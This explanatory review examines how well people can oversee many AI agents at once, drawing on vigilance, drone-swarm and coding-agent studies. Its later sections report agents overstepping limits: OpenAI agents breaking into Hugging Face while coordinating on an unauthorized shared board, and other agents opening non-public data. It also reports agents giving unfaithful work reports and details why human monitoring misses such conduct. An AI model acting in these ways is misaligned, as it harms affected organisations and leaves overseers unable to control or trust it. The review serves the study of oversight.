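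She also learns only from the deviations she notices. In the experiment with chasing dots, the chance of detecting a brief deviation was roughly proportional to 1/N. If an overseer would catch 18% of an agent's brief deviations when watching it alone, the same rule implies the results in the table over 1,000 hours.

| Agents (N) | Deviations | Hit rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18% | about 2 | about 8 |
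| 20 | 200 | 1% | about 2 | about 198 |

With twenty agents, misbehaviour would seem just as rare to the overseer as with one, but she would miss about 25 times as many deviations. But if the deviations were long or obvious enough to catch nearly every time, she would notice the extra ones, which might keep her expectations realistic.

When only one agent misbehaves, adding normal agents gives the overseer more harmless work to review without adding any misbehaviour, so the share of cases with something wrong in them falls.

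More agents also mean a faster stream of events. If each coding agent takes one action a minute, the overseer sees an action every three seconds with twenty agents and every two seconds with thirty. Parasuraman's early review of the evidence concluded that, in tasks that require comparison from memory, sensitivity is at risk when events are 2.5 seconds apart or less. See and colleagues found losses outside that range too, so longer intervals aren't necessarily safe. Still, the link between faster events and lost sensitivity is a reason to expect a larger group to be more tiring to watch.

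Stopping early could also do more harm in a large group. An overseer who tends to give up after twelve clean logs would finish a group of ten but leave eight agents unchecked in a group of twenty. This is an inference from separate findings on rarity and search. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, for instance, kept the number of items at six, so it did not test the effect of group size.

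### Does the laboratory exaggerate?

Laboratory vigilance tasks leave out much of what keeps people alert at work. Volunteers have little at stake, and nobody interrupts them. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call was enough to restore performance. Klein and Feltmate acknowledge "a degree of unreality" in many studies. Changing a task to improve the statistics can make this worse. Jerison, a vigilance researcher, objected that deliberately raising the false-alarm rate to get a reliable d′ might remove the features that make a task a test of sustained attention.

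Trust in automation may also work differently on the job than in the laboratory. *Understanding Is Key* observed rail signallers using an automated system in normal operation and only partly replicated the laboratory findings. How well signallers understood the automation, more than its reliability or competence, distinguished those who intervened often from those who seldom did. Signallers who understood the automation better and had more faith in it were also more content to let it run unmonitored. The observations concerned trust and intervention, so they don't show how many failures a signaller would miss.

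The decline also appears outside the classic laboratory tasks. In 1977, Swets reviewed about 30 further vigilance studies, roughly half of them industrial. He found that observers' criterion for reporting a signal consistently grew stricter with time. Where sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. Other researchers have since found a vigilance decrement in cyber-intrusion detection, semi-automated train operation and industrial process control.

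Accident records also show that trained people can stop monitoring even when their own lives are at stake. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to NASA's aviation safety database, in which 77% of incidents with suspected over-reliance on automation also involved a probable failure of vigilance. They also describe an Eastern Airlines crash in clear weather, in which the crew concentrated on a red warning light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending. These records can't show how often such lapses happen, because they leave out uneventful flights.

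Laboratory studies could also understate the problem. The studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed used low-prevalence conditions of 1% to 30%, while the rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks is well below 1%. The near-perfect automation in Foroughi and colleagues' study still made two errors in 40 minutes. Some of the systems that Gouraud and colleagues discuss fail once in ten million hours of use, and no experiment can have a volunteer watch for long enough to reproduce that.

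## Can people tell which agent is at fault?

An overseer who has noticed trouble still has to work out which agent to stop, and how hard that is depends on how far the damage has spread. If one of twenty coding agents makes stray edits that break software they all share, every agent starts failing its tests. The overseer is almost certain to notice, but any of the twenty could have caused the failures. If the edits affect no other agent's work, they show up only in the record of the agent that made them. The overseer may take days to notice them there, but once she does, she knows which agent is responsible.

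### Faults that spread through a group

In Pang and Liu's emergency-response experiment with six simulated drones, 51% of participants found the local group containing the failed drone, but only 11% found the drone itself. The failed drone could reach only 40% or 70% of normal speed and drifted steadily sideways, and the effects spread quickly among the drones. Participants watched a video of each mission, said whether a fault had occurred, identified the drones whose motion looked faulty, and rated their trust in the swarm and in particular drones.

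A simplified version of the drones' steering rule shows why the failed drone is so hard to pick out. Suppose that at every step, each drone adopts the average velocity of all six, and the failed drone's motor then adds a sideways push of size b. The difference in velocity that identifies the failed drone stays at b. But each push also shifts the average by b/6, so the sideways drift that alerts an observer keeps getting faster. The whole swarm is drifting at speed b after six steps and at 10b after sixty.

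In the actual simulation, the leading drones also steer towards the destination, which limits the drift. Even so, in the scenario where the drones flew from one planned inspection to the next, the swarm's heading was wrong by 40° and the swarm finished about 20 metres from its target, on a map 50 metres across.

A related experiment by Pang and Liu (2020), *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response*, fits this account. Participants watched three consecutive missions, again with six drones, of which one or two had failed. Their judgments of whether faulty drones were affecting the swarm were correct 55% of the time in the first mission, 96% in the second and 89% in the third. Pang and Liu attribute the low first figure to the accumulated errors still being small at that point. Everyone saw the missions in the same order, so practice may account for some of the rise.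 Participants also had to identify the faulty drones, but Pang and Liu published no scores for that part.

In another scenario of the emergency-response experiment, the swarm had to divert to a car accident. Pang and Liu write that 41% of people identified the failed drone from abnormal cooperation around it and 17% identified it from its own motion. These figures may not measure the same things as the 51% and 11%. Read literally, they mean that 58% found the right drone. But if the 41% found only the local group, as in the planned-inspection scenario, then 17% found the drone.

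Guessing could also produce figures like these. Picking one of six drones at random would be right 17% of the time, and a random group of three would contain the failed drone half the time. Pang and Liu don't state how large the groups were or how many drones a participant could name. The results therefore show that people often didn't name the failed drone, but not how much better than chance anyone did.

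Identifying the failed drone would have helped the swarm a lot. Pang and Liu were testing a control method in which each drone gives less weight to information from drones that a human distrusts. With the failed drone's influence reduced, the swarm finished 2 metres from its target, and its heading error fell from 40° to 3°. An overseer who distrusted a working drone instead would make things worse. In the simplified version above, removing one working drone from the average would raise the failed drone's share from a sixth to a fifth.

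The best time to identify the faulty drone is soon after the fault begins, while the other drones are still flying normally. An overseer who finds all twenty coding agents failing their tests could likewise go back to the earliest failure and check which agent edited the code just before it.

People also sometimes fail to notice that a swarm is degrading. *Detecting swarm degradation* repeated an earlier experiment on flocking robots, some of which stopped moving with the group. It again found people "not competent" at detecting the degradation or estimating how far it had gone. The robots' clustering correlated with the swarm's reliability, so the simulations probably contained useful evidence that people overlooked.

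### Checking a named suspect

People do better when a warning has already pointed them to a suspect and they can check it against evidence that the other agents haven't affected. Researchers at Duke University tested this with *GPS spoofing*, an attack in which false satellite signals make a drone report the wrong position, so the operator's map shows it on its planned route while it flies somewhere else. The attack doesn't affect the drone's camera, so the operator can compare the camera's view with the location shown on the map.

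*Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, describes the simulator and an experiment with 36 people. Each person flew two 18-minute missions, one with three drones and one with six. Their main job was to count road intersections through the drones' cameras, but they also had to steer the drones around hazards. Across the two missions, each participant received 15 notices warning that a particular drone might have been hacked. Seven of these were false. After each notice, the participant either sent the drone home or dismissed the notice.

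Participants recognized 78% of the real attacks and wrongly accepted 16% of the false notices. By the formulas given earlier, their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8, with almost no bias towards either answer. They had a tutorial and a practice session but no formal training in spotting attacks.

Every real attack triggered a notice within 20 seconds that identified the drone to check, so the 78% doesn't measure how often people can find a hacked drone unaided. The notices probably also explain why accuracy was no worse with six drones than with three. The extra drones gave participants more work, and hazards did more than three times as much damage to the drones, but participants still had only one suspected drone to check at a time.

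Notices were also real much more often than they would be in most jobs. About half were real, and roughly 85% of participants' "hacked" verdicts were correct. If one notice in twenty were real and people judged them just as well, only about 20% of those verdicts would be correct.

Participants compared road patterns in 59% of 641 checks, with an error rate of 15%. They relied on changes in terrain in 24% of checks, with an error rate of 20%, and on landmarks such as distinctive buildings in 17%, with an error rate of 19%. Roads may be the better guide, but a difference this small could be chance. *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019) analysed the order of operators' actions, apparently in the same experiment. The analysis used a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen stages of a task from people's actions, and found two dominant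 strategies. There was no significant difference in how often they led to the right answer.

Participants who took longer over their checks were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.38. The Duke team took this as a sign that early detection is better. But confused operators also take longer, so the correlation doesn't show that hurrying would help. In the ship game, people who took longer tended to be more accurate.

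The checks didn't visibly hurt the main job of counting intersections, since the time people spent on them was unrelated to how accurately they counted. People who spent more time counting made somewhat fewer correct checks (correlation −0.28). Every mission included security notices, though, so the experiment can't show how much better people would have counted without them.

When operators check a drone could matter as much as how they check it. A careful attacker moves the drone off course gradually, because automatic detectors would catch a sudden turn. In Elfar and colleagues' model, if the drone tries to fly north, the attacker can at most turn it north-east or north-west. A camera check is of little use if the drone's real and reported positions look alike, as two stretches of countryside might. The team therefore wrote software that plans the route and schedules the checks together,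 so that operators check the drone when the places it might really be look clearly different from the place it reports.

In a further test of the idea, human participants saw a target location with two other images and chose the one less likely to be confused with it. One image came from places that a drone under attack could reach on the shortest route, and the other from places it could reach on the route planned for safe checking. Participants who had enough time tended to pick the image from the safer route. Those under tight time limits showed no clear preference, and said they had mostly picked the upper image because they had no time to look at the lower one. A well-timed check may therefore not help an overseer who is rushed.

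An overseer of coding agents could similarly check them during jobs in which a deviant agent would act differently from a normal one. If an agent can't access other agents' folders during a job, she can learn almost nothing from a clean log of that job about whether the agent makes stray edits. She also needs evidence that the agent can't falsify, such as the camera provided for the drones. The computer's record of who changed each file would be better evidence than the agent's account of its work.

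### Fault or malice?

Once the overseer has found the deviant agent, she may want to know whether it has a bug or an intruder controls it. Bullock and colleagues had participants make this judgment about a simulated swarm, and those who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate. Interacting may still help, because the participants who did more of it may have differed from the others in other ways too. The variety of their tests may also matter more than the number, as it seemed to in the ship game. Bullock and colleagues expect results to depend strongly on the details of the task, and think operators will need specific training.

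A faulty agent and a malicious one can do the same thing. To distinguish them, the overseer needs behaviour that is more likely from one than from the other. A bug that sends edits to the wrong folder will probably hit whichever folder the faulty instruction points to. A malicious agent is more likely to choose folders that contain passwords, and to change targets if someone moves the passwords.

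Malice is also probably much rarer than error, so the evidence for it has to be strong. Suppose one deviation in fifty is malicious, and the overseer sees behaviour that is five times as likely from an intruder as from a bug. The chance that an intruder is responsible is then:

5 / (5 + 49) ≈ 9%

The overseer should usually guess that the cause is a bug, but that doesn't necessarily mean she should restart the agent. If restarting an agent controlled by an intruder would cost the company fifty times as much as keeping a faulty one switched off, she should keep the agent off whenever the chance of an intruder is above about 2%. An experiment that scores only her label would miss this. If she said "bug" and kept the agent off, it would mark her wrong when the answer was "intruder", even though her decision was sensible.

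The overseer also has to consider the possibility of malice. In *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, Gay ran simulations in which Air Force personnel supervised an unmanned vehicle system with help from an automated attack detector called Sentinel. Sentinel's alerts didn't make operators suspicious by themselves, but they could prompt operators to look for more information, which could then lead to suspicion. More suspicious operators responded faster. In the Duke experiment, by contrast, participants knew from the start that they were looking for hacked drones. An overseer who is told only that agent 7 is behaving unusually may never ask whether someone is attacking the company.

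### One bad agent can lower trust in the others

Overseers can also misattribute fault by holding one agent's errors against the whole group. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, 2022) gives the example of a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails. If she loses trust only in the cruise control, her trust is *component-specific*. If she also loses trust in the car's other automated systems, psychologists call it *system-wide trust*, even though what spreads is her distrust.

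Psychologists first studied the effect with simple instruments. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice had 36 people monitor two gauges, each with its own automated aid, during a tracking task that simulated a drone flight. The aids differed in reliability. In their related *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), people who had a perfectly reliable aid alongside an unreliable one tended to treat the two as a unit. People may do this partly to save effort, since someone busy with another task can remember one overall impression more easily than two separate records. If so, the effect should be stronger with twenty agents than with two.

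In *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016), participants supervised four simulated drones, each with software that classified targets as friendly or enemy. When one drone was inaccurate and participants received information about performance, they checked the software's decisions more often, spent longer on the images and made more errors. They also rated the other three drones as less trustworthy, although those drones were always right.

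The lower ratings for the three accurate drones are the clearest evidence of system-wide trust. The extra checking would make sense if participants only checked the inaccurate drone, and that drone's bad advice might explain their extra errors. The result also suggests that performance information isn't enough to keep people's trust in each agent separate. It might even cause the problem by drawing attention to errors that people would otherwise have missed. Walliser and colleagues recommend carefully designed cues and training to counter the effect.

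When one drone proves faulty, an overseer can reasonably trust the others somewhat less, since drones that run the same software may share the same fault. But a good record should quickly restore her trust. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a second drone has the fault, and that the fault would make it right only 70% of the time. A faulty drone would then get ten images in a row right about 3% of the time. If the second drone does get ten right, the chance that it has the fault falls from 50% to about 3%.

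The same reasoning is less reassuring for AI agents. If twenty coding agents run on the same language model and one misbehaves because of how the developer trained the model, the others may do the same when they get a similar opportunity. If they haven't had that opportunity yet, their good records are weak evidence that they would behave well. If one agent misbehaves because an intruder has taken over its account, the overseer has less reason to suspect the rest. Whether she is right to distrust the whole group depends on why the agent misbehaved, and she often doesn't know that.

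Distrust might also spread differently depending on how an aid fails. Psychologists distinguish *compliance*, which means acting on a warning, from *reliance*, which means taking silence as a sign that all is well. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* examines whether one aid's false alarms and misses affect trust in neighbouring aids differently. An overseer would check too little if false warnings about one agent led her to ignore warnings about all of them, but too much if one missed deviation led her to doubt every agent that had no warning.

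### Does distrust spread in swarms?

Results with robot swarms are mixed. *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions* (Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues) describes an earlier experiment in which Capiola's team showed people recordings of swarms searching for targets. The larger the share of degraded robots, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm in future.

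Hamdan and colleagues then let 23 people take part in the search. Each swarm had 256 robots, and one minute into a three-minute trial, between 5% and 50% of them degraded. An on-screen panel showed participants when this had happened. They could then change the swarm's direction once, and they earned ten cents for every target it found. This time, the share of degraded robots had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the swarm, how willing they were to rely on it, or how soon they stepped in.

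The failure to find an effect is weak evidence that trust held up. Average trustworthiness ratings fell from 3.67 out of 5 when 5% of the robots had degraded to 3.09 when half had. The pandemic cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues calculate that the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect was slightly larger than the one they observed. Each participant's change of direction also altered what the swarm did next, so, unlike with the recordings, participants were not all judging the same behaviour.

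Even a clear drop in trust could be an accurate judgment rather than unfair treatment of the good robots, because a swarm in which half the robots have degraded probably is less reliable. A later online experiment partly addressed this problem by controlling for how many targets each swarm had found. People still said they were less willing to rely on the more degraded swarms, and they also thought those swarms were worse at finding targets. This fits system-wide trust better than it fits accurate judgment.

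None of these swarm experiments shows what happens when a single robot fails. Even at the lowest level of degradation in Hamdan and colleagues' experiment, about 13 robots had degraded. Participants rated the swarm as a whole, so their ratings can't show whether they would have trusted a working robot less because of its faulty neighbours.

### What it costs to judge agents as a group

An overseer who judges agents as a group checks the good ones too much and the faulty one too little. Suppose each of four drones classifies 40 images. Three drones are always right, and the fourth gets 12 images wrong. The overseer has time to check 40 images. If she divides her checks equally, she uses 30 of them on the accurate drones and catches about three of the 12 errors. If she checks only the inaccurate drone, she catches all 12.

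This arithmetic implies that the overseer checks the inaccurate drone too little, but Walliser and colleagues don't include that in their list of effects. An alarmed overseer might well check every drone more than before, and the inaccurate one would still get fewer checks than it should.

The balance between the two problems probably changes with the size of the group. In the example, the four drones are right 92.5% of the time on average, which might be low enough to make an overseer distrust all of them, including the accurate ones. If there were twenty drones and only one was inaccurate, the average would be 98.5%, and she might see no reason to check any of them.

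The suspicion scores used earlier show how much evidence an overseer loses this way. Suppose she makes n observations of each of N agents but keeps track only of the group's average score. One deviant agent whose scores are higher by δ raises that average by δ/N. The average also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√(Nn). Her sensitivity to the presence of a deviant agent is therefore:

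d′ = δ√n / √N

With a δ of 0.3 and 148 observations of each of twenty agents, an overseer who sees separate records would have a d′ of 3.65 for each agent. With only the group average, her d′ would be 0.82, so she would usually miss the problem. Even if she noticed it, she couldn't tell from the average which agent to stop.

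## How well have people overseen groups of AI software agents?

AI software agents leave most of their evidence as text, including their written reasoning, the code they change and their *tool calls*, which are the commands they send to other programs. An overseer can see a drone leave its route by glancing at a map, but to catch a coding agent editing the wrong file, she has to read a line in a log and know that the file belongs to another agent. The edit stays in the record, but she can read only one passage at a time, and the agents write much faster than she reads.

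### How long twenty agents' work takes to read

*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that wrote between 33.9 and 46.8 tokens per second. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, roughly three-quarters of an English word. The average adult reads about 5.3 tokens per second.

Suppose each of the twenty coding agents writes 40 tokens per second, but spends only a quarter of each hour writing and the rest waiting for tests and other programs. The 40 is from the middle of the measured range, and the quarter is a guess. Each agent then writes 36,000 tokens an hour, and the group writes 720,000, or about 540,000 words. At 5.3 tokens per second, the overseer would need nearly two hours to read one agent's hourly output and about 38 hours to read the whole group's. That reading speed is for ordinary non-fiction, and code probably takes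 longer to understand.

If the overseer read without a break and picked passages at random, she would cover about 2.6% of the text. The misbehaving agent makes nine stray edits in a day, so she would have about a 21% chance of reading at least one of them, and a single stray edit would not be enough to show that the agent was misbehaving.

According to figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported by Long and colleagues, a single user task leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Reading that much takes about 13 minutes, so an overseer who read everything could check four or five tasks an hour.

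People therefore tend to read summaries, which the agent itself often writes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that checking work afterwards depends on accurate information about what the agent changed, tested and delivered. It describes an earlier study in which a programmer relied on a comment in AI-generated code that described something the code didn't do. Some actions don't show up in the finished code. For example, an agent can read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the code.

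### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Recent experiments have mostly tested whether people notice wrong results, not whether they can find a misbehaving agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology firm each ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, watch it browse and take over at any time.

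Of the 31 attempts that reached a result, 16 got it wrong. Participants did worst when they asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of those 12 attempts gave a wrong result. In six of the 12, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family didn't qualify for residents' prices, one because the agent raised the question and the other because of happening to watch at the right moment. In a different task, one of these two read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two.

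The 16 wrong results don't give a miss rate, because some people noticed an error but couldn't fix it, and one person noticed one but thought it acceptable. A second study came closer to measuring detection. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They could see the agent's full record along with one of three kinds of summary.

The published percentages imply these totals across the three summaries:

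| Agent's answer | Judgments | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 69 | 36 (52%) |
| Right | 36 | 33 (92%) |

Treating the 52% as a hit rate and the other 8% as a false-alarm rate gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 and a response bias (c) of about 0.66, which means people leaned towards accepting the agent's answers. These figures are rough because participants could also answer that they had too little information, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted as correct for some questions, and because the questions differed between summaries.

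Two-thirds of the agents' answers in the study were wrong, a much higher error rate than an overseer would normally face. People become more reluctant to report problems as problems get rarer, so an overseer whose agents are usually right might catch less than half of their errors. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. For the same reason, overseers would be more likely to miss a misbehaving agent if its stray edits looked like sensible shortcuts.

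Participants also had only one answer to judge at a time, and spent about seven minutes on each while thinking aloud. At that pace, checking one answer from each of twenty agents would take about two hours and twenty minutes.

In the third study, another twelve people found errors faster with a redesigned display but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display were. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as it was for the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*.

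### What people miss when they run several agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Three agents was the most common number. The most that each participant had run at once was usually between three and eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to twenty agents in the cloud.

Even these experienced users missed agents that had stopped to ask a question or hit an error, and noticed only when they happened to return to that window. Ten of the 14 kept all their agents visible at a glance, but looking away briefly still led to missed updates. One developer forgot an agent's instructions before getting back to it.

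A stopped agent is relatively easy to notice, because its screen no longer changes and its work doesn't get done. An agent that edits the wrong folder looks as busy as the other nineteen. People who miss stopped agents would probably miss an agent like this more often, though the interviews give no rates for either.

In a follow-up experiment, 16 developers worked through coding tasks in two 20-minute blocks. The peak number of agents they chose to run at once averaged 2.31 with ordinary tools and 3.25 with a tool for planning and monitoring. The tool made people feel better informed about which agents had finished or needed help, but their sense of control didn't improve significantly. Long and colleagues didn't require participants to review the code and didn't measure how accurately they could review it, so the experiment doesn't show how many agents people could oversee well.

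None of these studies measured how often people identified one deviant agent among normal ones, so they give no basis for estimating a hit rate at twenty agents. The closest result is the 52% for people who judged one finished answer at a time. Most of the earlier evidence suggests that the rate would fall as agents are added.

### What people approve and when they interrupt

Many coding agents stop and ask for permission before certain actions, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file. This gives the overseer a chance to prevent harm if she looks at what she is approving. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of action. It found that 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files, and 36% for connecting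 to the internet or outside services.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action. Reviewing code and approving actions seem to be largely separate habits, so an employer can't assume that a good code reviewer will also notice an agent opening the wrong files.

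Developers who knew about the risks tended to review agents' actions less carefully. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the lax review came first. Some developers may have learned about the risks because their own agents had caused trouble.

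Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve requests with less scrutiny, and they didn't add more safeguards to compensate. This would be reasonable if they had good grounds to trust their agents, but it means human review may be least careful where agents act most independently.

When asked why they interrupted agents, 65% of the developers said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Fewer said the agent was about to modify files it shouldn't touch (35%) or run a risky command (34%). Edits to off-limits files could be a less common reason to interrupt because they happen less often, or because developers see them less often.

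These are self-reports from a sample that wasn't meant to represent all developers. Wu and colleagues excluded 380 of the 583 submissions they received, many because the respondent had finished too quickly to have answered carefully. They also cite usage records, which don't rely on self-report, from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be moving from checking every request to watching the work and stepping in. They may also give their agents longer and harder jobs, which would give them more reasons to interrupt.

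Approval and interruption rates don't measure how much misbehaviour people catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. One overseer rejects four of the harmful requests and 20 harmless ones. Another rejects 24 requests at random. Both approve 97.6% of requests, but the first catches 80% of the harmful ones and the second catches about 2.4% on average. A company could tell the two apart only if it knew which requests were harmful, and ordinary usage records don't contain that information.

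### Finding the agent that made a task fail

In some systems, several agents divide up one task. One might search the web, another read files and a third write the answer. When the answer is wrong, a person has to work out which agent caused the failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 such systems and had three experts on AI agents identify the agent responsible for each one.

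They needed a rule for deciding which agent was at fault when several had made mistakes. They called a mistake *decisive* if correcting it and all the steps after it would have turned the failure into a success. The agent at fault is the one that made the earliest decisive mistake. For example, suppose one agent copies the wrong price from a website and another later adds up the prices incorrectly. Correcting the price and the later steps would make the total right, so the agent that copied the price is at fault.

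The experts had to read each log and follow each agent's reasoning. They sometimes also had to visit the websites an agent had used, because a missing fact might mean either that the website didn't have it or that the agent had overlooked it. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes of one person's time per failure. At that rate, an overseer whose agents failed twice an hour would spend about 55 minutes of every hour working out which agent was at fault.

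Each expert also marked 15% to 30% of their attributions as uncertain, and some disagreed about these cases before discussing them and reaching a consensus. Zhang and colleagues used the agreed answers as the correct ones, so the study can't be used to measure people's accuracy, because the experts could all have agreed on the wrong agent.

An overseer of twenty coding agents has a harder job than the experts did in one respect. The experts knew from the start that every task had failed, whereas a stray edit might not make any task fail for weeks. Her job may be easier in another respect, because the computer records which agent changed each file. The experts could see from their logs which agent had taken each step, but had difficulty deciding which step had mattered.

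### How automated methods did on the same failures

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same logs to language models. In one method, the model read a whole log and named the agent and step at fault. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped when it found a mistake. In the third, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

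The best scores were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step, averaged over tests that supplied the correct answer to the original task and tests that didn't. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On logs from a hand-built team of five agents, the best method found the right step 8.77% of the time.

These scores don't measure how well people do, because people supplied the answers the models were scored against. The scores are also from 2025. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are now well behind the best available, and current models would probably score higher. The gap between the agent and step scores should matter less to an overseer than to a programmer, because an overseer can stop an agent without knowing which step went wrong. But if she wants to check the model's finding before acting on it, knowing the step helps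 her see where to look.

### How companies found out about misbehaviour in 2026

Outside the laboratory, misbehaviour by AI agents has gone unnoticed for hours or even weeks. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before someone caught it, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August, between six and eleven weeks later.

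The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. The first public sign of the break-in was Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after the announcement.

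METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' records and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents were active, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorized. One secondary report gives a figure of 12,000 agents, but METR's figure is better because it comes from an investigation of the agents themselves.

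About 58% of the agents took part in the attack, so this was not a case of one deviant agent among many. Someone who read the full record of one agent chosen at random would probably have found an attacker, and reading two agents' records would have raised the chance to about 83%. If someone had been reading the records in time, noticing that something was wrong should have been much easier than finding one bad coding agent among twenty. Comparing each agent with the rest of the group would have worked badly, because most of the group was attacking and the agents that stayed out would have looked unusual.

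These incidents can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because misbehaviour that no one notices is never recorded as an incident. The known detection delays are probably too short, because they exclude misbehaviour that is still undiscovered. The number of false alarms is also missing.

### Can people keep up, and should they try?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents push people out of oversight, partly because of the amount of material to review. The reading-time arithmetic strongly supports that part of their argument. They also argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Someone who approves request after request stops paying attention to what she is approving, which they call *approval fatigue*. Someone who lets agents do her work gets less practice and becomes less able to recognize bad work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice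 in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when she has to.

Developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an AI agent, a step that older machines didn't have. If tired overseers approve anything that sounds confident, training could produce agents that write more confident summaries, which would make the next overseers even less careful.

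The paper argues a position without new data, and some parts of its argument are better supported than others. Wu and colleagues' survey is consistent with the claim about approvals, but it doesn't show that people became less careful over time. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it is still uncertain how much skill people lose when overseeing agents. The predicted training loop is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

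Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to overseeing agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine only returns pages to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize while the agent is still working. They accept that better displays and explanations would help, but doubt that a tired person would use them, and note that explanations can be wrong. They regard the claim that well-trained agents will make oversight unnecessary as an assumption about future systems, and point out that current laws and safety rules require oversight.

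People can review a selection of what agents do instead of following everything. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor agents according to the harm they could do, so that an agent running compliance checks on loans gets much more attention than one summarizing meetings. Computer security teams already sample network traffic, recording perhaps one in every 1,000 packets. Users also seem to want selective oversight. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 11 preferred agents to check in at key milestones and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents, 65% wanted a check-in before an agent changed critical or security-sensitive code.

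The two sides agree more than they first appear to. Mitchell and colleagues also treat expert attention as scarce, and their proposals include limiting what an agent may do without permission and reviewing related changes in batches. They object mainly to a person who is nominally in charge of everything but looks at very little.

How well selective review works depends on what gets selected:

overall hit rate = share of deviations selected × hit rate on the selected cases

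Suppose one action in 1,000 is deviant, and a filter selects 80% of the deviant actions and 2% of the normal ones. If all actions take equally long to read, the filter cuts the overseer's reading from 38 hours to about 47 minutes, which fits into the hour. About 4% of the actions she reads are now deviant instead of 0.1%, which should make her less inclined to assume that everything is fine. If she catches 52% of the deviant actions she sees, as people did with the browser agent's wrong answers, she will catch about 42% of all deviant actions. If she read the same amount at random, she would catch about 1%.

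The 80% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. A filter for dangerous single actions would select an agent that deletes a database, but it might never select one that makes nine small edits in the wrong folders. To catch the second agent, someone would also have to choose cases based on each agent's combined actions. Thirteen of the 21 *Hedwig* respondents worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and reviewing fewer things does not address that problem.

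A filter that selects actions for human review can also overload reviewers with alerts. Srikumar and Nguyen describe security analysts who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. In the example above, 25 of every 26 actions the filter selects are false alarms. Deciding whether an agent made a defensible choice on a loan application also takes knowledge of lending, so a company can't give the selected cases to whoever is free.

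An overseer who sees only selected cases may know too little about the rest of the work to judge them. Some of Long and colleagues' participants noticed this within 20 minutes. With a tool tracking the agents for them, one reported giving up an internal picture of the work, and another asked fewer follow-up questions. Nine of the 16 participants saw no difference between the setups in how easily they could verify the agents' output. These comments support Mitchell and colleagues' worry that people lose touch with what they oversee. Nobody could read everything twenty agents produce, but the overseer probably needs to follow some ordinary work closely enough to recognize what is unusual about the selected cases.

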